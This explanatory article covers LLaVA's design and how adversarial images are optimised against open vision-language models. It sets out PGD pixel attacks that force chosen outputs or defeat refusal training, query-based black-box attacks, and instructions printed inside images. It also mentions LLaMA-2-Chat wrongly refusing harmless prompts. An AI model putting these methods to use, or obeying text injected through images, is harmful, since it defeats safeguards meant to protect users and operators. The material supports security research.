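# LLaVA and the Security of Open Vision-Language Models: CLIP, LLaMA-2 and Adversarial Images

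## What are LLaVA, CLIP and LLaMA-2, and what is an adversarial image?

LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, is a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of people loading a car and ask what they are doing. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University released it in April 2023. They built it mostly from two existing parts, CLIP and a language model. CLIP is a network from OpenAI that turns images into lists of numbers. The language model in one version of LLaVA is Meta's LLaMA-2. The developers let anyone download the trained parameters, and security researchers soon began to use LLaVA to study adversarial images. These are images that someone has deliberately altered to make a model respond wrongly or as the attacker wants.

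### Tokens, vectors and next-token prediction

A program called a tokenizer first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, such as common words, pieces of rarer words and single characters. LLaMA-2's list has 32,000 entries. The model then replaces each token with its embedding vector, a list of numbers learned in training (5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2). Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The rest of the model computes only with vectors, so its input can include anything that can be converted into vectors of the right length, such as an image.

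The output is a probability for every token on the list, given everything that came before. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Rome" a low one. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. Training runs the same calculation on existing text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

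LLaVA works the same way, but its context also includes the image. The probability of each token in its answer therefore depends on the image as well as the question, so changing the pixels can change the answer.

### CLIP

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector.

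The training task is to match images with captions. A batch of N images and their N captions allows N × N pairings, of which N are true. For every pairing the training program computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors: it scales both to length one and takes their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. If uᵢ is the scaled vector of image i and vⱼ that of caption j, the loss for image i is

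−log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

where τ, the "temperature", is a trained number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The program computes the same loss for each caption against all the images and averages the two. Each image thus amounts to a multiple-choice question with N possible captions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairings per batch.

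CLIP's developers first tried to predict captions word by word, but dropped this because it was slow. A language model with 63 million parameters learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a crude baseline that ignored word order. Matching images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made that baseline four times as efficient.

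After this training, a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" have vectors that point in similar directions. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training, by comparing it with a sentence for each possible label and choosing the closest. The best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, about as many as an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

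LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, in the size called ViT-L/14, as its vision encoder. This network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only by resizing them and cropping them at random. This matters for security because the training did not reward the encoder for keeping its output stable when someone deliberately changes the pixels.

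### LLaMA-2-Chat and its refusals

Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version with 34 billion parameters, which Meta held back because it had not had time for enough red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults).

The base model only continues text. Meta made the conversational version, LLaMA-2-Chat, by training the base model on example dialogues and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

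Meta trained the model to refuse unsafe requests with the same methods but different data. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to RLHF with a separate reward model for safety. It also generated answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. More than 350 people took part in the red teaming. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, an early version of the model wrote a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, and a later version refused the same request. By their measures, the safety training made the model only slightly less useful. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, though the rate was much higher on harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

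The safety training held up fairly well against text attacks. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of automated attacks and defences, the LLaMA-2-Chat models had been the most robust against GCG, an automated search for strings of text that defeat safety training, and they remained the most robust against many of the other attacks. But LLaMA-2-Chat is a text-only model whose safety training contained no images, so there was little reason to expect the same resistance once LLaVA's developers gave it an image input.

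### The versions of LLaVA

"LLaVA" can mean several models, and the differences matter when one compares experiments.

| Version | Released | Language model | Input to CLIP ViT-L/14 | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 17 April 2023 | Vicuna | 224 × 224 pixels | One linear layer |
| LLaMA-2 variant | 19 July 2023 | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 224 × 224 pixels | One linear layer |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5 October 2023 | Vicuna-1.5 (7B or 13B) | 336 × 336 pixels | Two layers |

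The dates come from the LLaVA release notes, and LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, the project's list of downloadable models, gives most of the components.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which joined CLIP to Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had made by training Meta's first LLaMA on conversations shared by users. A small trained layer called the projector connects the two by mapping image features to vectors of the size the language model expects. Conversations about images were scarce, so the developers had GPT-4 write 158,000 examples from text alone, using captions and the coordinates of the objects in each picture. They kept CLIP's parameters fixed throughout training, and adjusted first the projector alone, then the projector and the language model together.

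The LLaMA-2 variant followed within a day or so of Meta's release of LLaMA-2. In a July 2023 note, the LLaVA developers called it a "technical preview" and reported that it was about as good as the earlier model at conversation about images. The main difference from the earlier model is that it starts from LLaMA-2-Chat, which has Meta's safety training. There is also a 7-billion-parameter version, but attack studies usually refer to the 13-billion-parameter one.

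LLaVA-1.5 is the best known of the three. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the projector a second layer, switched to the version of CLIP that accepts larger images, and added question-answering data from academic collections. Its language model, Vicuna-1.5, descends from LLaMA-2, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes, but it is not LLaMA-2-Chat and did not go through Meta's safety training. "CLIP plus LLaMA-2" therefore strictly refers to the July 2023 variant. Most later studies of adversarial images test LLaVA-1.5, and their figures for overriding refusals cannot be assumed to hold for the July 2023 variant. LLaVA-1.6 followed on 30 January 2024.

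All of these have open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone may download, but the licence terms changed. The LLaVA project page limited the original to research use and put its training data under a non-commercial licence. Early users also had to obtain Meta's LLaMA weights separately, because the developers published only the differences between those weights and their own. The LLaMA-2 variant and LLaVA-1.5 came as complete downloads under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which permits commercial use. The variant's files total 26.1 gigabytes on its Hugging Face page, *llava-llama-2-13b-chat-lightning-preview*. The project's later notice adds no restrictions of its own but binds users to the terms of the components, including OpenAI's terms for the data that GPT-4 wrote. These terms do little to hinder an attacker, because anyone who has the files can run the calculations that an attack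 requires, whatever the licence permits.

### Adversarial images, budgets and access

The classic adversarial image targets an image classifier, a network that assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "cat" with high confidence. Someone who has the network can compute the gradient, which gives how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the probability of "cat". The attacker then shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers that probability. A person still sees the same cat, but the classifier may now label it "toaster". Each change has almost no effect alone, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the small effects add up because they all lower the probability of "cat". Random noise of the same size usually has far less effect, because its changes largely cancel out.

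The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers write the budget as a fraction of that range. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, so a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 may take any red from 112 to 128, any green from 56 to 72 and any blue from 192 to 208. Attackers commonly search for the best image within the budget using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns the image to the allowed range after each one.

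The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and it matters only when the change has to go unnoticed. Users who want to get around a chatbot's refusals can upload any image they like, so they don't have to stay within a budget. An attacker who controls one part of a web page may be able to completely change one patch of a screenshot but nothing outside it.

Even simple classifiers have proved difficult to defend. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the best classifier of October 2020 was right on 65.88% of images, and the best of August 2023 on 70.69%. Attackers also have more possible targets with a vision-language model. They can choose a whole sentence instead of one wrong label out of ten, and adjust the pixels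 until the model is likely to produce each token of that sentence in turn.

How directly an attacker can do this depends on access. White-box access means knowing a model's architecture and weights, which is enough to compute gradients through it. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary user of a company's chatbot can. The distinction depends on what the attacker knows, not on where the model runs. If a firm runs an unmodified copy of LLaVA on a private server, an attacker who knows this can download the same weights and prepare an image on their own computer.

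### Why researchers chose LLaVA

Researchers first needed a model with public weights, and LLaVA was also convenient to study. The LLaVA-1.5 paper calls its design "perhaps the simplest architecture" for a model of this kind, and having few components makes an attack easier to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 set the best results on 11 benchmarks in October 2023, after about a day of training on eight processors. By the end of April 2023, a compressed copy of the original LLaVA could run on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, according to the release notes. The LLaVA-1.5 paper lists adversarial studies among the uses that others had already found for the model.

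Bailey and colleagues chose the LLaMA-2 variant for its performance and because its language model had been through RLHF. If a model that normally refuses certain requests does so with an ordinary photograph but complies with an altered one, the image made the difference. The test is slightly less clean here because LLaVA's developers kept training the language model after Meta had finished its safety work, so the variant's refusals may not be as firm as those of LLaMA-2-Chat itself.

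## How does LLaVA turn an image into something the language model can read?

LLaVA converts an image into a few hundred vectors, each the same length as the vectors for text tokens, and places them in the prompt alongside the user's text. The language model then processes the whole sequence as it would process text. The sizes below are for the LLaMA-2 variant with 13 billion parameters, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

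### From pixels to CLIP features

The software first resizes the user's image and crops or pads it to a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the square contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. CLIP ViT-L/14 divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 224 / 14 = 16, this gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each containing 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

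CLIP multiplies the 588 numbers of each patch by a trained matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers, then adds a second trained vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. It also puts one extra vector, the class vector, at the front of the sequence. During training, CLIP compares the final state of this vector with the caption. The 257 vectors pass through 24 layers, and in each layer self-attention mixes information between them. A vector that began as a piece of a dog's ear therefore comes to depend on the rest of the dog and the background, and a change in one corner of the image can alter every vector.

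LLaVA uses the vectors from the 23rd layer, the second to last. The training command in the LLaVA project's mid-2023 instructions selects this layer, as do the default LLaVA settings in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. Liu and colleagues compared this layer with the last one on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 90.92% correctly with features from the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from the last, a difference of about 41 questions out of 4,241. They suggest that the last layer holds more about the image as a whole and less about local detail. Another reason may be that CLIP's training uses only the class vector from the last layer, so that layer's other 256 outputs were never directly trained.

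LLaVA does not use the class vector. The reimplementation in EasyDeL, a machine-learning library, takes the chosen layer's output and removes this vector, which comes first, leaving 256 vectors.

### The projector

The CLIP vectors have 1,024 numbers each, and the language model expects 5,120. The projector makes up the difference with a single matrix multiplication:

H = W · Z

Z is a 1,024 × 256 matrix whose columns are the 256 CLIP vectors. W is the trained 5,120 × 1,024 matrix. H is 5,120 × 256, and each of its columns is one visual token. Every number in a visual token is a weighted sum of the 1,024 features of a single CLIP vector. The projector itself does not mix or merge patches, so it produces one visual token for each of the 256 CLIP vectors.

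W has 5,242,880 weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 10.5 megabytes, the size of the projector file on the variant's Hugging Face page and about 0.04% of the whole download. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses two matrices, with a smooth function called GELU between them that pushes negative values towards zero. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those two matrices would take up about 63 megabytes, so the file size also confirms that the LLaMA-2 variant has the simpler projector.

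For images of 336 by 336 pixels the patches keep their size and there are more of them:

| Step | 224-pixel input | 336-pixel input |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 150,528 | 338,688 |
| Patches | 16 × 16 = 256 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| CLIP features | 256 vectors of 1,024 | 576 vectors of 1,024 |
| Visual tokens (13B model) | 256 vectors of 5,120 | 576 vectors of 5,120 |

LLaVA-1.5 uses the larger image size, 336 pixels. Studies of "LLaVA with LLaMA-2" should state the image size too, because a 336-pixel projector for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat also dates from July 2023, according to the *LLaVA Model Card* that LLaVA's first author, Haotian Liu, published on Hugging Face (as liuhaotian).

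### 32 tokens or 256?

Bailey and colleagues, who attacked the LLaMA-2 variant, state that LLaVA converts an image into 32 tokens. They mention this when explaining why they gave 32 tokens to a text attack they ran for comparison.

The patch arithmetic gives 256 vectors, which matches the code. In the file that assembles the model's input, Liu (2023) passes CLIP's features through the projector and inserts every resulting vector into the prompt, without combining or discarding any. The size of the projector file also suggests that LLaVA keeps all 256, since a module that condensed them into 32 would need weights of its own. Vo explains that BLIP-2, another vision-language model, uses a connecting module to condense each image into a small fixed set of vectors, for example 32 or 64. The figure of 32 may have come from there, though this is a guess.

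The mistake doesn't affect the image attacks, which ran on the actual model, but it does affect the comparison with text, because the text attack had only an eighth as many prompt positions as the image.

### The prompt and the answer

A LLaVA prompt contains a placeholder where the image belongs. Liu's code looks up the vectors for the text before and after the placeholder and puts the visual tokens between them in a single sequence. With 40 text tokens and one image, the language model receives 296 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. In LLaVA-1.5's format, the image comes first in the user's turn, followed by the question. The code can also put special markers before and after the image, but the project's training command turns this option off, so only the vectors themselves and the surrounding words distinguish the image from text.

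Suppose the image shows a red stop sign and the user asks what colour the sign is. The sequence passes through the 40 layers of the language model, which then gives each token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. After the model has written "The sign is", the token "red" should have a high probability. The software keeps the intermediate results for the image and reuses them for the rest of the answer, so it does not need to run CLIP again.

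The visual tokens also stay in the context when the user asks follow-up questions about the same image, so one altered image can affect a whole conversation. LLaVA is trained on conversations of this kind, in which the image appears in the first turn and the answers in all the turns depend on it.

The language model has to infer how the patches relate to each other, and it sometimes fails. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA an image of a refrigerator that contained strawberries and yogurt, but no strawberry yogurt. When they asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. They describe this as treating the image like a "bag of patches".

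### The two training stages

Neither CLIP nor the language model was built to work with the other, so the developers had to train the connection. They used the standard objective for language models, with the image added to the context:

p(answer | image, instructions) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instructions so far, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Only the answers and the marks that end them count towards the loss, so the model learns to use visual tokens without learning to predict them.

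In the first stage the developers trained only the projector, W, on 595,000 captioned images from a web collection called CC3M. To cover many different things, they counted the noun phrases in all the captions, skipped phrases that appeared fewer than three times, and took at most 100 captions for each common phrase. They turned each pair into a short exchange by adding a request such as "Describe the image concisely", with the original caption as the correct answer. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 4,650 updates, and took under four hours on eight processors. Liu and colleagues compare this stage to training an image tokenizer to suit a fixed language model. The download *llava-pretrain-llama-2-13b-chat*, from liuhaotian, contains the result for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, and its only weights are a 10.5-megabyte projector file.

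In the second stage they trained W and the language model together on the 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written, and again left CLIP unchanged. Three passes through the data in batches of 32 came to about 14,800 updates and took under ten hours.

Liu and colleagues tested what each stage contributes. When they skipped the first stage and trained directly on ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. The second stage made a much larger difference to conversation. On 90 questions about 30 images, GPT-4 rated the model's answers against reference answers that a text-only GPT-4 had written from descriptions of the images. The fully trained model scored 85.1% of the reference answers' score, and a model without the second stage scored 21.5%.

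Much of LLaVA's ability to recognise things still comes from CLIP and the original language model. LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph and in a meme, although he does not appear in the training data for either stage. CLIP had presumably learned to distinguish his face during its own training, the language model had learned his name from text, and a projector trained on other subjects was enough to link the two.

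The figures of 595,000 and 158,000 apply to the original LLaVA. The LLaMA-2 variant came from a shorter recipe called LLaVA-Lightning, which takes about three hours and, by the developers' estimate, $40 of rented computing. It makes one pass through 558,000 captioned images and one through 80,000 instruction examples. The *LLaVA GPTQ Model Card* lists the same amounts for a compressed copy of the variant. At 128 examples per batch, the developers updated LLaMA-2-Chat's weights only about 625 times in the second stage, compared with 14,800 updates for the original, but we can't tell from this count alone how much of Meta's safety training survived.

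### How GPT-4 described images without any image input

GPT-4 wrote about photographs from COCO, a collection that people had captioned and labelled. For each photograph, GPT-4 received several captions and often a list of the objects with the coordinates of a box around each one.

In one example, five captions describe people packing luggage into a black vehicle in a garage. The object list contains entries such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]", where the four numbers give the edges of a box around the person as fractions of the image's width and height. GPT-4 could work out from this information that there were three people and that one stood further left than the others.

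GPT-4 wrote three types of text from such descriptions: 58,000 examples of conversation ("What type of vehicle is featured in the image?"), 23,000 detailed descriptions, and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning, such as a question about the difficulties the people with the luggage face. The developers instructed GPT-4 to write as if it were looking at the image, and to ask only questions it could answer with confidence. They wrote a few examples of each type for it to imitate, which were the only examples in the project written by people. They also tried ChatGPT, but found GPT-4 consistently better, for instance at spatial reasoning.

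This method was cheap, but GPT-4 could not check what it wrote against the picture. In the luggage example, it wrote that one backpack lay near the vehicle's left rear wheel. No caption mentions a wheel, so it must have guessed this from the coordinates. For security, it matters more that all three types of data pair an ordinary photograph with a helpful answer. They do not teach the model to disregard instructions in the image, or to give the same answer when someone has slightly altered the pixels.

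### Visual tokens need not match any word

A text token must be one of LLaMA-2's 32,000 vectors, but a visual token can have values that match none of them, and it changes slightly when the pixels change slightly. Bailey and colleagues call the image a "continuous input channel" for this reason.

A visual token will rarely match a word. The LLaMA-2 variant's projector is a single matrix with 1,024 columns, so all its outputs lie in a flat slice of the 5,120-dimensional space with at most 1,024 dimensions, and there is no reason for word vectors to lie exactly in that slice. Experiments also suggest a gap between visual tokens and words. Bailey and colleagues report that Bagdasaryan and others had tried to alter images until their vectors lay close to those of a chosen text prompt, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour much. Bailey and colleagues got the same result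 in informal tests. The language model can evidently use vectors that lie some way from those of any text, so a filter for forbidden words could not simply translate each visual token into a word and check it.

An image also gives an attacker many more options than text of the same length in tokens. Specifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 256 text tokens take roughly 3,800 bits. An image has 150,528 pixel values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits in total. If the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, most can still take 17 different values, which leaves about 615,000 bits to choose. Most of these choices will make no useful difference to the answer, so the figures measure only the size of the space.

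### Images and instructions share the same attention layers

The language model mixes information between positions by self-attention, as CLIP does. If eⱼ is the vector at position j, the layer computes for position i, in Vo's notation,

Attn(eᵢ) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V eⱼ

where W_V is a trained matrix and αᵢⱼ is a weight that sets how much position j contributes. To get the weights, the model multiplies eᵢ by one trained matrix and eⱼ by another, compares the two results, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. In a language model that writes from left to right, position i can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

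The same matrices apply to text and visual tokens. The formula does not depend on whether eⱼ came from the operator's system message, the user's question or a picture from an unknown website. Liu's code lets later text attend to visual tokens as freely as to other text. When the image comes before the question, the model can use the image while processing the question and each token of the answer. Other vision-language models, such as Flamingo, bring images in through separate attention layers.

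Text has a similar problem, since the system message and the user's request also share these layers. Any priority one has over the other is learned in training, and LLaVA's image examples don't teach the model what priority to give pictures.

An attacker may be able to use printed words in an image instead of optimising its pixels. LLaVA can read such words, although its training data rarely covered this. If a user asks for a summary of a photographed notice that contains the sentence "Answer in French", the model has to infer from context whether that sentence is text to summarise or an instruction to follow. It may infer this correctly, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

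### Every step from pixel to output score has a gradient

The path from the image to a token's score consists of matrix multiplications, additions and smooth functions, and each of these has a derivative. The chain rule combines them. If s is the score of an output token such as "red" and x is the vector of pixel values, then

∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂H · ∂H/∂Z · ∂Z/∂x

The right-hand factor describes how the pixels affect CLIP's features, the middle one how the features affect the visual tokens, and the left-hand one how the visual tokens affect the score. With the LLaMA-2 variant's projector, the middle factor is W, applied to each patch separately. The product of the three factors is the gradient of the score, which has one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values.

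An attacker can compute gradients through CLIP even though the developers kept it frozen, because freezing a network only stops its weights from changing during training. In LLaVA's first training stage, the training program improved W by passing gradients back through a frozen language model to calculate how the visual tokens affected the answer. The attacker continues the same calculation through CLIP to the pixels.

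The first and last steps have no useful gradient. In the last step, the software picks a token, but the scores already exist by then. In the first, an image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Bailey and colleagues rounded their pixel values after the optimisation finished, which moves each value by at most half a unit on that scale.

Text is less convenient for an attacker. A program can also compute a gradient for the vector of the word "red", but moving that vector slightly produces one that matches no token, so nobody can type it. Attacks on text therefore have to swap whole tokens and test which swaps help, whereas attacks on images can adjust all the pixels at once in small steps.

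## Why do open weights make it practical to optimise an image against the model?

Anyone who has LLaVA's weights can optimise an image with the same gradient calculation used to train the model, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels instead. Someone who can only send images to a model and read its answers has to estimate the gradient by trial and error, which usually takes thousands of queries and works only if the answers reveal enough information.

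### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

Training shifts the weights to make the correct answers to many thousands of examples more probable, so the weights have to suit all of them. An attacker needs the same loss for a single image. For an answer y of m tokens, it is

L(x, y) = −Σₗ log p(yₗ | q, x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁; θ)

where x is the image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, q is the text of the prompt, yₗ is the l-th token of the answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and the sum runs from l = 1 to m. Training lowers L by changing θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x.

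Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, set out two attacks in these terms for OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and looks for the change δ that makes the correct answer y least probable:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an answer ŷ in advance and makes it as probable as possible:

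minimise L(x + δ, ŷ) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ has one entry for each pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget.

For the earlier photograph of a red stop sign, the target might be "The sign is blue", with each word a single token. On the original photograph, the model might give the first three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and "blue" a probability of 0.002. The loss is then about 6.48, of which "blue" accounts for 6.21. If the attacker raises the probability of "blue" to 0.9 and the others don't change, the loss falls to 0.37. Software that always picks the most probable token will then write the whole sentence every time, while software that samples tokens according to their probabilities will write it about 69% of the time.

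An image made this way is tuned to one question. An image hijack has to work across many user prompts, so the attacker adds up the losses for a large set of prompts and minimises the total, as Bailey and colleagues did. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compare such attacks to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen language model to a new task by optimising its input. Prompt tuning can change a model's behaviour about as much as retraining its weights, which makes the broad effect a single image can have less surprising.

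Holding the weights fixed also saves memory. Training all of a 13-billion-parameter model requires storing a gradient for every weight, and usually some running averages as well. An attacker needs to store gradients for only 150,528 pixel values, although the weights and intermediate results still have to fit on the graphics card.

### One step of projected gradient descent

PGD finds approximate solutions to both problems. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update for an untargeted attack. With the sign reversed for a targeted one, it reads

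xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, ŷ)) )

xᵗ is the image after t steps, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. The minus sign lowers the loss. An untargeted attack has a plus sign there and the correct answer y in place of ŷ.

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a red value rises from 120 to 130 under a budget of 8/255, Π lowers it to 128. It also keeps every value within the range that an image file can store.

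Using only the signs of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most, but this makes sense because the budget limits each pixel value separately. As long as the loss changes in proportion to the pixels, the attacker gains by moving every value as far as the budget allows, however small its effect.

### A worked example: "cat" or "dog"

Suppose a simple classifier decides between "cat" and "dog" by computing a score from 150,528 pixel values:

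s = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

The number b is a constant, and every weight wᵢ is either +0.001 or −0.001. The probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50%. One photograph of a cat has a score of −1, which gives "dog" a probability of 27%.

The gradient of s with respect to xᵢ is just wᵢ. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by that amount and lowers every value that has a negative weight. Each change adds about 0.0000157 to the score. Together they add

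150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

The score rises from −1 to 1.36, and the probability of "dog" rises from 27% to about 80%. Half the budget would have changed the label.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

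The gradient's signs are therefore about 388 times as effective as random ones, although both change every pixel by the same amount. This is why a model can work well on noisy photographs but fail on an adversarial image with much fainter changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if each input changes by the same small amount. This attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It changed pixels by up to a quarter of their full range, which is easy to see, but those images have only 784 pixels.

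### Where a real network departs from the linear picture

In the cat and dog example, one step gives the best possible attack because the gradient is the same for every image. LLaVA's gradient changes as the pixels change, so the signs computed for the original photograph may be wrong for many pixels by the time the image reaches the limit of the perturbation budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the example to explain their weakness too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on image classifiers made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and moving along the signs of the gradient crossed between pieces more often than moving in a random direction. These results rule out the strict version of the argument, in which the network is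 linear all the way from the original image to the altered one. Many small changes can still add up, but the attacker has to recompute the gradient along the way.

Schlarmann and Hein measured how much recomputing such an attack takes. They attacked OpenFlamingo's captions for 100 photographs with a budget of only 1/255, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The middle column gives CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones. The model scored about 84 on unaltered photographs. Human-written captions shuffled at random among the photographs score about 3.

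| Gradient steps | CIDEr after an untargeted attack | Success of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

A single step did some damage but never produced the chosen sentence. Longer sentences are harder to produce. In a larger test with 500 steps and the same budget, a four-word sentence appeared in 52% of cases and an eight-word one in 4%. Raising the budget to 4/255 increased these rates to 100% and 84%.

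A curved loss could also cause PGD to get stuck. PGD only moves to somewhat better images nearby, so it could stop at a poor one while a much better one existed elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at clearly different images with nearly the same loss, so the starting point hardly mattered. Their networks were small classifiers for handwritten digits and tiny photographs. For vision-language models, the main evidence that PGD does not get stuck is that the attacks usually succeed.

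### Gradients or queries

An attacker who has the weights can compute all 150,528 entries of the gradient by running the model once forwards and once backwards. This takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary run.

Without the weights, an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate a gradient by raising each pixel value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the results. This requires two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one gradient of a 224-pixel image. At one query a second, that would take three and a half days. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated 536,406 queries per gradient for a classifier with larger images, and added that a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps.

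Cheaper estimates exist. Chen and colleagues updated a few pixels at a time and gave priority to the important ones. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead added random noise to the whole image many times. They recorded how much each noise pattern raised the probability of the target label and averaged the patterns, weighting each by its effect. The average points roughly along the gradient. They used this to make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label:

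| What the attacker can see | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the attack with probabilities would cost under $30 and the attack with labels alone about $6,500.

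Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports success against a commercial image-recognition service with 10 to 20 queries. However, its benchmark tests count any wrong label as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a chosen label.

All these counts come from classifiers. To make a vision-language model output a chosen sentence, an attacker has to make every token in that sentence probable. If the service returns only text, most small changes to the image leave the answer unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing about the gradient from them. Token probabilities would tell the attacker more, but many services do not return them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request.

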